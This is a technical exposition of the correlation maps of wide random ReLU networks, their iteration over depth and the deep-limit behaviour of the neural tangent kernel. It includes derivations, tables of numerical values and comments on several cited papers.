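Differentiating the series for R term by term gives the series for Σ. This follows from the rule hₙ′ = √n·hₙ₋₁. If φ has coefficient aₙ on hₙ, then φ′ has coefficient √n·aₙ on hₙ₋₁. The square of that coefficient, n·aₙ², is the coefficient of xⁿ⁻¹ in the derivative of aₙ²xⁿ. The Hermite expansion thus gives a second proof of R′ = Σ that does not use φ″.

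The coefficients of R sum to R(1) = 1. Daniely and colleagues calculate that those up to x² sum to 0.9774 and those up to x⁴ to 0.9907. Since no coefficient is negative, the omitted terms are largest at x = 1, so the degree-4 polynomial is within 0.01 of R for every x. The series for Σ converges more slowly, and its coefficients up to x⁵ sum to only 0.895.

The non-negative coefficients also make Σ and R valid kernels. For inputs a and b of length 1, the term x is their inner product. The term x² is the inner product of two longer lists, one with all products of two coordinates of a and the other with the same products for b. Similarly, xⁿ uses products of n coordinates. Multiplying each list by the square root of its coefficient, which is real because the coefficient is non-negative, and joining the lists gives one long vector per input. The inner product of two such vectors is the whole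 series. Conversely, Schoenberg proved that a continuous function of the cosine is a kernel on spheres of every dimension only if its power series has no negative coefficients.

Squaring removes the signs of the aₙ, so any choice of signs gives an activation function with the same kernel, as Bietti and Bach (2020) note in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*. For example, reversing only the sign of a₀ lowers ReLU by twice its mean, giving max(0, z) − 0.798, which has the same map R as ReLU. The maps agree only when the pre-activations have variance 1, because the lowered function, unlike ReLU, does not scale with its input.

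### The shape of R

R increases because its slope, Σ, is positive for every x above −1. *Ergodicity Breaking and High-Dimensional Chaos in Random Recurrent Networks* (2025) uses Price's theorem in the same way to show that a correlation function of recurrent networks increases. R is also convex because Σ increases with x. Daniely and colleagues show that every dual activation is non-decreasing and convex between 0 and 1, and for ReLU both properties extend down to −1.

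Because R is convex, its curve lies above its tangent at x = 1. That tangent is the line y = x, since R(1) = 1 and the slope there is Σ(1) = 1. So R(x) > x for every x below 1, which means that a wide random ReLU layer reduces the angle between any two inputs that do not already point in the same direction.

This depends on the slope at 1 as well as on convexity. Voigtlaender considers clipping z to the range from −τ to τ. The average product of two clipped values is also convex for correlations between 0 and 1, and it is 0 for perpendicular inputs because clipped values average to zero. After normalisation, the curve therefore goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. A convex curve never lies above the straight line between its endpoints, so the clipped correlation is at most x for any x between 0 and 1.

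For perpendicular inputs, U and V are independent, so the average product of the ReLU outputs equals the product of their averages. Each average is 1/√(2π), so R(0) = 2/(2π) = 1/π ≈ 0.318. The lowest value is R(−1) = 0, since ReLU outputs are never negative.

The two facts R(x) > x and R ≥ 0 are closely related. Because Σ(−x) = 1 − Σ(x), the formula for R gives

R(x) − x = R(−x).

The layer raises the correlation of a and b by an amount equal to the correlation it would give a and −b. For the 60-degree pair, R(0.5) − 0.5 and R(−0.5) are both 0.109.

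### The expansion near correlation 1

Over many layers the correlation approaches 1, so the behaviour of R near that point matters most for deep networks. Let x = 1 − ε with ε small. The share of gates that differ is then about √(2ε)/π, as found earlier for the steep end of Σ, so

Σ(1 − ε) ≈ 1 − √(2ε)/π.

Since R′ = Σ and R(1) = 1, the distance of R from 1 is the area under Σ between 1 − ε and 1:

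1 − R(1 − ε) ≈ ∫₀^ε [1 − √(2s)/π] ds = ε − (2√2/(3π))·ε^(3/2).

The power 3/2 comes from integrating the square root in Σ. The constant 2√2/(3π) is about 0.300, and the next term is of order ε^(5/2), so the approximation is good even for inputs that are far apart.

| ε = 1 − x | Exact 1 − R | Approximation | Reduction in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3910 | 0.3939 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.09046 | 0.09051 | 9.5% |
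| 0.01 | 0.009700 | 0.009700 | 3.0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000997 | 0.0000997 | 0.30% |

The closer two inputs already are, the smaller the share of the remaining distance that one layer removes. That share is about 0.3·√ε.

For a smooth activation function, the first correction would be a multiple of ε². Applying Price's theorem twice shows that the second derivative of its map at x = 1 is proportional to the average of φ″(U)², which is finite. For ReLU, φ″ is a spike at zero, and R″ = 1/(π√(1 − x²)) grows without limit as x approaches 1. Bietti and Bach link the fractional powers to the decay of the power series coefficients. The coefficients of xⁿ shrink like n^(−3/2) for Σ and n^(−5/2) for R, so the series for Σ converges more slowly.

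In terms of the angle, the fractional power disappears. Substituting ε ≈ θ²/2 turns ε^(3/2) into a multiple of θ³, and the angle after one layer is

θ′ ≈ θ − θ²/(3π).

A ReLU layer maps inputs 10 degrees apart to outputs about 9.8 degrees apart. To a first approximation, it leaves small angles unchanged. Among the arc-cosine kernels of order 1 and above, only the ReLU kernel, which has order 1, does this. Cho and Saul showed in 2011 that Jₙ(θ) ≈ Jₙ(0)·[1 − n²θ²/(2(2n − 1))] for n ≥ 1, so a layer of order n multiplies small angles by n/√(2n − 1). This factor is 1 for ReLU and about 1.15 for squared ReLU.

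They also found that the surface formed by the ReLU outputs is intrinsically flat, meaning that distances measured along it equal distances between the inputs. If an input of length 1 turns through 60 degrees, both the input and its output vector, scaled by He initialisation, travel 1.05 units. However, the straight-line distance between start and finish is 1 for the inputs and only 0.88 for the outputs, because the output path bends more.

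## Applying the maps many times

In a deep ReLU network, the cosine between two inputs' representations passes through R once per layer. Write cₗ for the cosine after l layers and θₗ for the corresponding angle. In the infinite-width limit, with He initialisation,

cₗ₊₁ = R(cₗ).

The whole sequence therefore depends only on the starting value c₀, the cosine between the two inputs.

### Starting from perpendicular inputs

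For perpendicular inputs, c₀ = 0, and applying R repeatedly gives

0, 0.318, 0.494, 0.605, 0.681, 0.736, …

Over the first five layers, the angle falls from 90 degrees to 71.4, 60.4, 52.8, 47.1 and 42.6. After ten layers the cosine is 0.872 and the angle is 29.4 degrees. Opposite inputs follow the same sequence one layer later, because R(−1) = 0 means they are at 90 degrees after the first layer.

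A graph of the curve y = R(x) and the diagonal y = x shows where the sequence converges. Moving vertically from the current correlation on the horizontal axis to the curve, then horizontally to the diagonal, leads to a point directly above the next correlation. Each step goes to the right because R(x) > x for every x below 1, and no step goes past 1 because R is increasing and R(1) = 1. The sequence therefore converges, and its limit must be a fixed point because R is continuous. The only fixed point of R is 1, so the correlation of every pair of inputs converges to 1, in ever shorter steps.

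Correlations between real images change in the same way at initialisation. Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, measured correlations between pairs of photographs in a network of twelve ReLU layers with 256 units each. The average correlation rose from close to 0 at the input to about 0.90 at layer 12, and applying R twelve times to 0 gives 0.897. The network also switched off one unit in a thousand at random, which makes little difference over twelve layers. After 35 passes through the training data, the average at layer 12 had dropped to 0.76. R does not describe this effect of training.

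### He initialisation and the edge of chaos

The slope of the correlation map at 1 determines what happens to inputs that are very similar. If the slope is below 1, the gap 1 − cₗ shrinks by at least a constant factor per layer, and researchers call the network ordered. If the slope is above 1, similar inputs move apart, and the network is chaotic. The edge of chaos is the boundary between these two cases, where the slope is exactly 1.

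For ReLU, R′(1) = Σ(1) = 1, because two identical inputs open the same gates. He initialisation therefore puts a ReLU network at the edge of chaos. Hayou and colleagues show that no other choice of weight and bias variance does this while keeping the size of the signal constant. With weight variance 2/n, any random bias adds its variance to the signal at every layer, so the signal grows without limit.

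Kaiming He and colleagues had derived this variance by requiring only that the signal keep its size. Fernandez Sarmiento points out that the two criteria agree for ReLU but not for activation functions in general. The mean square of the output determines how the size of the signal changes, and the mean square of the gate determines the slope at 1. These two mean squares are equal for ReLU.

In a ReLU network without biases, changing only the weight variance can make the signal shrink or grow from layer to layer, but the cosine still follows R. Exponential convergence requires biases as well. In one of Hayou and colleagues' examples, the weights have variance 1/n and the biases have variance 1. The variance of the pre-activations converges to 2, half of which comes from the biases. Both inputs receive the same biases, so the correlation map becomes 1/2 + R(x)/2, with slope 1/2 at 1. The gap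 1 − cₗ then shrinks by at least half at every layer.

### The rate of convergence

At the edge of chaos, the slope alone gives no rate, and we need the next term in the expansion of R. Let εₗ = 1 − cₗ. From the expansion near correlation 1,

εₗ₊₁ ≈ εₗ − s·εₗ^(3/2), with s = 2√2/(3π).

Hayou and colleagues solve this by following εₗ^(−1/2) instead of εₗ. Raising both sides to the power −1/2 gives

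εₗ₊₁^(−1/2) ≈ εₗ^(−1/2)·(1 − s·√εₗ)^(−1/2) ≈ εₗ^(−1/2) + s/2.

Each layer therefore adds nearly the same amount, s/2, to εₗ^(−1/2). After many layers the total is about sl/2, whatever the starting value, and so

1 − cₗ ≈ 4/(s²l²) = 9π²/(2l²).

Since 1 − cₗ ≈ θₗ²/2 for small angles, the law for the angle is simpler:

θₗ ≈ 3π/l.

The table compares the law with the results of applying R repeatedly, starting from perpendicular inputs. The last column uses the map 1/2 + R(x)/2 from the network with biases.

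| Layers | Angle θₗ | 1 − cₗ by iterating R | 9π²/(2l²) | 1 − cₗ with biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4° | 0.128 | 0.444 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 18.5° | 0.0515 | 0.111 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 4.8° | 0.00358 | 0.00444 | 3 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 1,000 | 0.53° | 0.0000431 | 0.0000444 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ |

At ten layers the law is more than three times too high, and it becomes accurate only in very deep networks. Part of the error comes from a logarithmic term that the law omits. If we keep one more term in the expansion, each layer adds 1/(3π) + θ/(6π²) to 1/θ, and the second part sums to about ln(l)/(2π) over l layers. For perpendicular inputs, fitting the remaining constant numerically gives θₗ ≈ 3π/(l + 1.5 ln l + 4.4), which is within 4% of the true angle from ten layers onwards.

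Two inputs separated by a small angle of θ₀ radians are roughly where a very different pair would be after 3π/θ₀ layers. For inputs one degree apart, that is 540 layers, so another 100 layers reduce the angle only to about 0.84 degrees. Over the same 100 layers, the angle between perpendicular inputs falls from 90 degrees to 4.8.

Fernandez Sarmiento iterated R numerically and fitted a power of l to the gap, obtaining an exponent of 1.987, close to the predicted 2. Smooth activation functions at their edge of chaos converge more slowly, with a gap proportional to 1/l. ReLU converges faster because, when ε is small, the ε^(3/2) term in its expansion is much larger than a smooth function's ε² term.

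### What a very deep ReLU network computes

After 100 layers, even opposite inputs have a correlation of 0.9964, so the layers have compressed the whole range of input correlations, from −1 to 1, into the interval from 0.9964 to 1. Martens and colleagues call a network's correlation map degenerate when it sends most of this range to a tiny interval. The distance between two inputs can then barely be inferred from the distance between their outputs, and they argue that such a network trains very slowly, generalises poorly, or both.

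Suppose the network ends with a linear unit that produces a single number. For an input a with d coordinates, this output is Gaussian over random draws of the weights, with mean zero and variance 2‖a‖²/d. As the depth grows, the outputs for any two inputs become perfectly correlated. Two perfectly correlated Gaussian variables with mean zero differ only by a constant factor, which here is the ratio of the input lengths. Hayou and colleagues conclude that the network's output tends to

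C·‖a‖,

where C is a random number that depends on the weights but not on the input. A very deep ReLU network therefore still registers how long its input is, but no longer its direction. If all inputs have the same length, the network computes a constant function, which Jakub and Nica describe as a form of degeneracy separate from vanishing or exploding gradients.

The output approaches this limit more slowly than the correlation does. For two inputs of equal length, the typical difference between their outputs, divided by the typical size of one output, is √(2(1 − cₗ)). This ratio is close to θₗ in radians, so it shrinks like 1/l, while 1 − cₗ shrinks like 1/l². For perpendicular inputs, the ratio is 0.51 after ten layers, 0.32 after 20 and 0.085 after 100. In the network with biases, it is 0.028 after ten layers.

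These numbers agree with Hayou and colleagues' plots of the outputs of random networks with 100 units per layer. With the biases, the output of a ten-layer network was almost flat. With He initialisation, the output of a 20-layer network varied much more, although its dependence on ‖a‖ was already becoming visible.

### Iterating Σ

Step units output their gates, so in a network of step units the correlation changes from layer to layer according to Σ. By direct calculation, perpendicular inputs give

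0, 0.5, 0.667, 0.732, 0.762, 0.776, 0.783, …

This sequence does not approach 1. It converges to about 0.790, where Σ(x) = x. In terms of the angle, the condition is

cos θ = 1 − θ/π,

which holds at θ ≈ 37.8 degrees. The slope of Σ there is 1/(π sin θ) ≈ 0.52, so each layer roughly halves the distance to the fixed point, and convergence is exponential.

Correlation 1 is also a fixed point of Σ, since identical inputs stay identical. But the slope of Σ at 1 is infinite, so this fixed point repels nearby correlations. For a small angle θ in radians, the angle after one layer is about √(2θ/π), which is much larger than θ. Two inputs one degree apart are 6.0 degrees apart after one layer, and 14.9, 23.5, 29.6, 33.3 and 35.4 degrees apart after the next five. Even inputs a thousandth of a degree apart reach 9.8 degrees after three layers. This last example depends on infinite width. In a layer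 of 10,000 units, such a pair would usually have identical gates.

A deep network of step units therefore also loses information about how similar its inputs were, but differently from a ReLU network. Any two inputs that point in different directions, whether one degree apart or 90, end up 37.8 degrees apart. The output of a linear unit is then the sum of a random number shared by all inputs, which accounts for 79% of the variance, and a random number that is independent for each input direction. This function is discontinuous everywhere, like the output of a chaotic network.

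Starting from perpendicular inputs, Σ gives 0.5 after one layer and R gives 0.318. By layer 7, R is higher, at 0.809 compared with 0.786 for Σ. After that, Σ stays just below 0.79 while R keeps rising toward 1.

### One attracting fixed point for every nonlinear activation

ReLU and step units follow a general rule. In *Emergence of Globally Attracting Fixed Points in Deep Neural Networks*, Joudaki and Hofmann (2024) prove that the correlation map of every nonlinear activation function, scaled to have mean square 1, has exactly one attracting fixed point. The correlation between any two inputs that are neither identical nor opposite converges to this fixed point, which lies between 0 and 1.

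Most of the result follows from the shape of the map. Let κ be the correlation map of a general activation function. Like every dual activation, κ is convex between 0 and 1, and κ(0) is at least 0. A convex curve can cross the diagonal at most twice, and one crossing is at 1 because κ(1) = 1. If the slope at 1 is at most 1, the curve stays above the diagonal to the left of 1, and every sequence converges to 1, as it does for R. If the slope at 1 is greater than 1, the curve is below the diagonal just left of 1, so it must meet the diagonal once more. The slope at that second point is less than 1, so sequences that start near it converge to it.

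A negative fixed point is geometrically impossible. If every pair of inputs converged to a correlation of −0.6, for example, three inputs would all end up more than 120 degrees from one another, which is impossible for any three vectors.

Joudaki and Hofmann distinguish four cases by the value of κ at 0 and its slope at 1.

| κ(0) | Slope at 1 | Attracting correlation | Convergence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
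| 0 | above 1 | 0 | exponential | tanh |
| positive | below 1 | 1 | exponential | sigmoid |
| positive | exactly 1 | 1 | power of depth | ReLU, exponential function |
| positive | above 1 | between 0 and 1 | exponential | step units, GELU |

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has its fixed point at 0.76. ReLU belongs in the third row because R(0) = 1/π and R′(1) = 1. Step units belong in the last row because Σ(0) = 1/2 and the slope at 1 is infinite. For that row, the theorem gives the largest of three quantities as the rate. For step units, these are 0.5, 0.52 and 0.14. The largest, 0.52, is the slope of Σ at its fixed point, so the bound equals the true rate here.

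For maps with slope exactly 1, the theorem gives the bound

1 − cₗ ≤ (1 − c₀)/(1 + αl(1 − c₀)), with α = 1 − κ(0) − κ′(0).

For ReLU, α = 1 − 1/π − 1/2 ≈ 0.182. The bound is correct but loose, because it shrinks like 1/l while the true gap shrinks like 1/l². For perpendicular inputs, the bound after 100 layers is 0.052, about 15 times the true gap of 0.00358, and after 1,000 layers it is more than 100 times too large. The proof must hold for the slowest possible map, so it treats all the power-series terms beyond the linear one as if they were quadratic. This gives a reduction proportional to ε² per layer, while ReLU's higher terms produce a larger reduction, proportional to ε^(3/2). For the exponential function, the gap shrinks like 2/l, so the bound has the correct power of l.

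Joudaki and Hofmann misclassify ReLU in their table, listing its slope at 1 as 0.95 and its convergence as exponential. They list only the exponential function as converging as a power of depth. They also say that ReLU satisfies a corollary that requires a slope below 1. Under this corollary, the representations of any two inputs become numerically indistinguishable after ln(1/δ)/ln(1/κ′(1)) layers, where δ is the numerical precision. For 32-bit numbers they take ln(1/δ) to be about 88, which with a slope of 0.95 gives roughly 1,700 layers. The exact slope is Σ(1) = 1, so the denominator is zero and the corollary does not apply. At the true rate, a ReLU network would need about 10²⁰ layers to shrink the gap to the same δ.

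The 0.95 probably comes from truncating a power series, since the coefficients of Σ up to x²⁵ sum to 0.950. The error affects only the classification of ReLU, not the theorem.

The convergence was known before Joudaki and Hofmann's work. *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2022) restates a result from Daniely and colleagues that the correlation map of the whole network tends to a single constant between 0 and 1 as layers accumulate. It also credits Poole and colleagues with showing in 2016 that the convergence is exponential whenever the slope at 1 differs from 1. Joudaki and Hofmann add the division into four cases, with an explicit bound for each that holds at every depth.

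### Cho and Saul's stacked kernels

Cho and Saul's 2009 experiments tested iterated arc-cosine maps on real classification problems. Their kernel for l + 1 levels takes the angle θ⁽ˡ⁾ between two inputs after l levels and applies the single-layer formula to it again:

k⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(a, b) = (1/π)·[k⁽ˡ⁾(a, a)·k⁽ˡ⁾(b, b)]^(n/2)·Jₙ(θ⁽ˡ⁾).

For order n = 1 this iterates R, and for n = 0 it iterates Σ.

Cho and Saul used these kernels in support vector machines to classify two sets of 28 × 28 greyscale images. The first task was to tell whether a rectangle was wider than it was tall, and the second was to tell whether a white region was convex. The rectangle set had 12,000 training images and the convexity set had 8,000, with 50,000 test images in each. The kernels had one to six levels. The first level had order 0, 1 or 2, and all later levels had order 1, since the other orders performed poorly there.

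| Task | Arc-cosine kernels, range of test error | Best earlier support vector machine | Deep belief network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 22.36–25.64% | 24.04% | 22.50% |
| Convex shapes | 17.15–20.51% | 19.13% | 18.63% |

A deep belief network is an older kind of deep network that learns one layer at a time before final training. The best arc-cosine kernels beat it on both tasks, and kernels with several levels often did better than kernels with only one.

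Cho and Saul suspected that the other orders lose or distort the lengths of the inputs. Order 2, for instance, squares the length at every level. If one input is 10% longer than another, its feature vector is about 450 times as long after six levels.

The fixed points of the maps suggest another explanation, which Cho and Saul did not test. Six applications of Σ take correlations of 0 and 0.5 to 0.783 and 0.786, less than 0.004 apart. Six applications of R take them to 0.777 and 0.835, which are 0.058 apart. Six applications of Σ also widen a one-degree angle between inputs to 35 degrees, whereas R barely changes it. With six levels of order 0, a classifier would therefore receive about the same similarity for nearly every pair of distinct images, including pairs that are almost the same. Order 2 has the same problem in a milder form. By direct calculation, its slope at a correlation of 1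 is 4/3, so it also drives similar inputs apart, and its attracting fixed point is at a correlation of about 0.38, where the slope is 0.71. Of the three orders, only order 1 keeps similar inputs close together over many levels.

Both explanations predict that order 1 works best, so these experiments cannot distinguish them. Scaling all the images to the same length would help separate the two explanations, because the lengths would then carry no information. If order 0 still failed at higher levels, the fixed point would be the better explanation.

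Order-0 kernels can work at several levels in another design from the same paper. Cho and Saul's "multilayer kernel machines" extract the main directions of variation after each level and keep only those that help to predict the label. On handwritten digits with patches of other images as background, their best such machine used order-0 kernels at all five levels. Neither explanation applies directly to these machines, because selecting features between levels changes both the lengths and the angles that the next level receives.

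## How Σ enters gradients and training

In the forward pass of a ReLU network, the cosine between two inputs' representations changes from layer to layer according to R. Training uses gradients, which pass backward through the ReLU gates from the output to the weights, so the similarity between the two inputs' gradients changes according to Σ.

### Backpropagation through gates

Backpropagation computes how much a slight change in each pre-activation would change the network's output. The derivative of ReLU is the gate, so the gradient at a unit's pre-activation is the gradient at the unit's output multiplied by its gate.

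In a network with one hidden layer of 900 units and a linear output unit with random weights v, the gradient of the output with respect to pre-activation i is vᵢ when gate i is on and 0 otherwise. For the 60-degree pair, about 450 units are on for each input and about 300 are on for both, so the cosine between the two gradient vectors is about 300/450 = Σ(0.5). R does not appear because this cosine does not depend on the sizes of the pre-activations.

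The same factor arises between two hidden layers. Let δ(a) and δ(b) be the gradients at the pre-activations of the layer above, for inputs a and b. The gradient at the output of a unit in the layer below is a weighted sum of the entries of δ. With He initialisation and m units in the lower layer, the weights have variance 2/m, so the product of these sums for the two inputs averages (2/m)·δ(a)·δ(b). Both gates are on with probability Σ(c)/2, where c is the cosine between the lower layer's two inputs. Adding over the m units gives

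m · (2/m) · (Σ(c)/2) · δ(a)·δ(b) = Σ(c) · δ(a)·δ(b).

For identical inputs the factor is Σ(1) = 1, so He initialisation also preserves the average squared size of the gradients. The calculation assumes that the weights are independent of δ, although the forward pass uses the same weights. The resulting dependence vanishes in the infinite-width limit.

The factors multiply across layers. In a network with ten hidden layers, the 60-degree pair's representations reach a cosine of 0.898 at the last hidden layer. The pair's gradients start with a cosine of 1 at the output weights, which falls to 0.08 as they pass backward to the first layer's pre-activations.

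### The neural tangent kernel

A small gradient descent step on a training input b moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient of the output at b. The output at another input a then changes in proportion to the inner product of the gradients at a and b, which is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) and written Θ(a, b). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named it in 2018 and showed that in the infinite-width limit it is a deterministic function that stays constant during training. With the squared loss and very small steps, the rate of change of the output at a is then the sum of −Θ(a, b) times the current error at b over all training inputs b.

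These are the dynamics of kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values between the new input and the training inputs. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* proves that a fully trained ReLU network makes nearly the same prediction at any given test input as kernel regression with Θ, if the network is wide enough and its initial output is small.

We derive Θ for ReLU layers without biases by drawing all weights with variance 1 and multiplying each layer's outputs by √(2/m). The network's random functions have the same distribution as under He initialisation, but its kernel no longer grows with the width. Let the inputs have length 1, and let Θₗ be the kernel of a network with l hidden layers and a linear output. With no hidden layer, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input, so Θ₀ = c₀.

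Now add a hidden layer. The gradient with respect to the new output weights is the last layer's output vector, and the inner product for two inputs is cₗ₊₁. For all the earlier parameters, each pre-activation of the new hidden layer is the output of a network with l hidden layers, whose kernel is Θₗ. The gradient reaches those parameters through the gates, which multiplies the kernel by Σ(cₗ). Terms that pair two different units average to zero because the output weights are independent. The result is

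cₗ₊₁ = R(cₗ),  Θₗ₊₁ = cₗ₊₁ + Θₗ·Σ(cₗ).

With one hidden layer this gives Θ₁ = R(x) + xΣ(x), which is also the derivative of xR(x), since R′ = Σ. At x = 0.5, the output weights contribute 0.609 and the hidden weights 0.333, for a total of 0.942. For an input paired with itself, every cosine and every Σ is 1, so the kernel is l + 1. Dividing by l + 1 gives a normalised kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs. For the 60-degree pair, the first five layers are:

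| Hidden layers l | Σ(cₗ₋₁) | cₗ | Θₗ | Θₗ/(l + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.609 | 0.942 | 0.471 |
| 2 | 0.708 | 0.684 | 1.351 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 1.738 | 0.434 |
| 4 | 0.764 | 0.779 | 2.107 | 0.421 |
| 5 | 0.784 | 0.810 | 2.463 | 0.410 |

As depth increases, the cosine of the representations rises while the normalised kernel falls, so two inputs can have more similar representations at the top of the network but less similar gradients.

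### The deep limit of 1/4

In a deep network the angle between two inputs is about 3π/l, so

Σ(cₗ) = 1 − θₗ/π ≈ 1 − 3/l.

The recursion becomes Θₗ₊₁ ≈ 1 + Θₗ(1 − 3/l). Trying Θₗ = kl gives k(l + 1) = 1 + kl − 3k, so k = 1/4. For any two inputs that do not point in the same direction, the kernel therefore grows like l/4. The kernel of an input with itself grows like l, so the normalised kernel tends to 1/4 for every such pair.

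Writing the kernel as a sum over layers shows where the 1/4 comes from. The weights just above layer j contribute cⱼ times the product of all the later Σ factors. When j is large, cⱼ is close to 1 and the product is about (j/l)³, so the sum over all layers is about l/4. The first half of the network contributes about a sixteenth of this sum, compared with half of the kernel of an input with itself.

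How soon the limit matters depends on the starting angle. The table gives the normalised kernel, computed from the recursion.

| Hidden layers | 90° apart | 60° apart | 1° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.471 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.373 | 0.973 |
| 100 | 0.272 | 0.278 | 0.789 |
| 1,000 | 0.253 | 0.254 | 0.379 |

Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that at the edge of chaos the kernel divided by depth converges to the same constant for all distinct inputs of equal length. They showed only that this constant is between 0 and 1 times the corresponding value for an input with itself. The error at depth L shrinks like log(L)/L. Away from the edge of chaos, they found that the kernel converges exponentially to a constant.

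St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove the limit of 1/4 for ReLU but state a convergence rate of 1/L. The rate should be (ln L)/L, because the more exact law for the angle has 3π/θₗ growing like l + 1.5 ln l, which makes the kernel grow like l/4 + (3/8) ln l. If the rate were 1/L, the distance from 1/4 multiplied by the depth would level off, but numerically it rises from 2.8 at 100 layers to 3.8 at 1,000 for the 60-degree pair.

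St-Arnaud and colleagues also place their network in the ordered phase. They leave out the factor 2 of He initialisation, so the signal's mean square halves at every layer. They then normalise the kernel, which removes this shrinkage, and their cosines follow R as before.

The constant 1/4 is specific to activations with a corner. For smooth activations such as tanh at the edge of chaos, the gap 1 − cₗ shrinks like 1/l and the slope of the correlation map is about 1 − 2/l, so the same argument gives a limit of 1/3. This agrees with the results for tanh and the error function in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019).

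### What a nearly constant kernel does to learning

For n training inputs of length 1, the kernel values form an n × n matrix. In the deep limit, the normalised matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 1/4 everywhere else. One eigenvalue is (n + 3)/4. The entries of its eigenvector are all equal, so this eigenvector corresponds to raising or lowering all the outputs together. The other n − 1 eigenvalues are all 3/4.

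Gradient descent removes the error along each eigenvector at a speed proportional to the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, so the time needed to fit the training data depends on the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Here it is

((n + 3)/4)/(3/4) = 1 + n/3.

The condition number is about 334 for 1,000 training inputs and does not increase with further depth. The network can therefore still fit its training data, but the step size must shrink like 1/l because the unnormalised eigenvalues grow with depth.

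In the limit, the network memorises its training set but does not generalise to new inputs, because a new input has the same normalised kernel value, 1/4, with every training input. If the initial output is zero, kernel regression predicts the sum of the training labels divided by n + 3 for every new input. This prediction is zero when the labels have mean zero.

Xiao and colleagues make this distinction general, using the condition number to measure trainability and arguing that a network cannot generalise once its predictions no longer depend on the data. In their analysis of tanh and error-function networks, depth makes ordered networks harder to train but leaves them some ability to generalise. In chaotic networks, depth improves the condition number, but the ability to generalise decays exponentially. At the edge of chaos, predictions for zero-mean labels decay more slowly, as 1/l.

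### The spectrum over a dataset

In *MLPs at the EOC*, Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025) give bounds for finite depth. They assume that the width is infinite, the network is initialised at the edge of chaos and no two training inputs are parallel. Their activation functions have the form a·s + b|s|, which includes ReLU (a = b = 1/2) and the absolute value (a = 0).

They first show that the final angle alone nearly determines the kernel. For ReLU and inputs of length 1,

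Θₗ ≈ (3π/8)/sin(θₗ/2) − 1/8,

with an error that shrinks like 1/l. The right-hand side is an upper bound. For the 60-degree pair, it gives 28.25 after 100 layers, where the recursion gives 28.04. After ten layers it gives 5.08 instead of 4.11, so the approximation is useful only in deep networks.

This gives the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by n, the number of training inputs. For inputs of length 1 and a large number of layers l, the largest eigenvalue is about l/4 and the others are about 3l/(4n). The condition number approaches 1 + n/3 from above, so on this measure a deeper network is easier to train. More training inputs increase the condition number, and the bounds loosen when the inputs differ in length. In closed-form calculations for 32 random points on a sphere in 16 dimensions, the condition number fell with depth towards the predicted limit of about 11.7.

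The speed of convergence depends on b²/(a² + b²), which is 1/2 for ReLU and 1 for the absolute value. Terjék and González-Sánchez conclude that the absolute value is the best choice in this family for conditioning, but that does not make it the best choice for learning. The condition number improves because the kernel entries approach a common value, which also erases the differences needed to make predictions for new inputs.

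### Matching depth to the dataset

Some of those differences remain at any finite depth. St-Arnaud and colleagues ask how deep an infinitely wide ReLU network can be while its predictions still depend on the input. They assume the inputs lie on the unit sphere but assume nothing about their distribution, whereas earlier results required it to have a probability density.

The normalised kernel gets close to its limit of 1/4 only when the depth is much larger than 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the cosine between the two inputs after the first hidden layer. For inputs one degree apart, this threshold is about 81 layers, which fits the table above, where their normalised kernel is still 0.789 at 100 layers. As a dataset grows, its closest inputs get closer together, so the threshold for them rises.

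When inputs are close, however, their rows in the kernel matrix are almost equal, so the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero and fitting every label exactly makes the predictions unstable. St-Arnaud and colleagues show that stopping training after a time much shorter than the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue bounds the size of the predictor. The bound grows in proportion to the number of training inputs and does not guarantee accurate predictions.

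The paper's worked example has 2³⁰ random inputs in 128 dimensions. It gives 1.37 as a very probable upper bound on the threshold 1/√(1 − ρ), but the calculation uses a bound on the angle as if it were a bound on the cosine. By direct estimate, the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.67, which gives a threshold of about 1.9. Both values are small because random points in many dimensions stay far apart even when there are a billion of them, so the kernel starts to flatten within a few layers.

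### Training only the biases

Chaudhari and Moura study a setting in which training depends on Σ but not on R. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units. They draw the hidden weights from a Gaussian distribution and the output weights from +1 and −1, freeze both, and train only the hidden biases.

Changing a unit's bias by a small amount changes its pre-activation by a proportional amount, whatever the input, and the output responds only if the gate is on. The gradient with respect to the biases is therefore the list of gates, with a fixed sign and scale for each unit, and the NTK is

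Θ(a, b) = (C/m) × (number of units on for both a and b),

where C is a constant set by the scales of the weights and biases. This holds exactly at any width and at every moment of training. At initialisation its expected value is (C/2)·Σ(cos φ), where φ is the angle between the two inputs after each has gained an extra coordinate for the bias.

The kernel can change only when a gate flips. Between flips, training is ordinary least squares with the gates as features. This regression can fit any set of training labels if and only if the gate vectors of the training inputs are linearly independent. Two inputs with identical gates receive identical updates, however far apart they are.

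Chaudhari and Moura prove that over a fixed training time, the number of gates that flip for each input grows at most in proportion to √m, so the share that flips shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m. This is because training moves each bias less in a wider network, so only units whose pre-activation was already close to zero can flip.

The experiments used 30 training inputs and 500 test inputs on a sphere in five dimensions, with 3,000 steps of training on a smooth target function. Here C = 2, so the expected kernel is exactly Σ(cos φ). The last column shows how far the trained network's test predictions were from those of least squares on the initial gates, relative to how far the least-squares predictions moved from initialisation.

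| Width | Gates flipped per training input | Share flipped | Relative change in kernel | Difference from fixed-gate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 6.5% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 57 | 5.6% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
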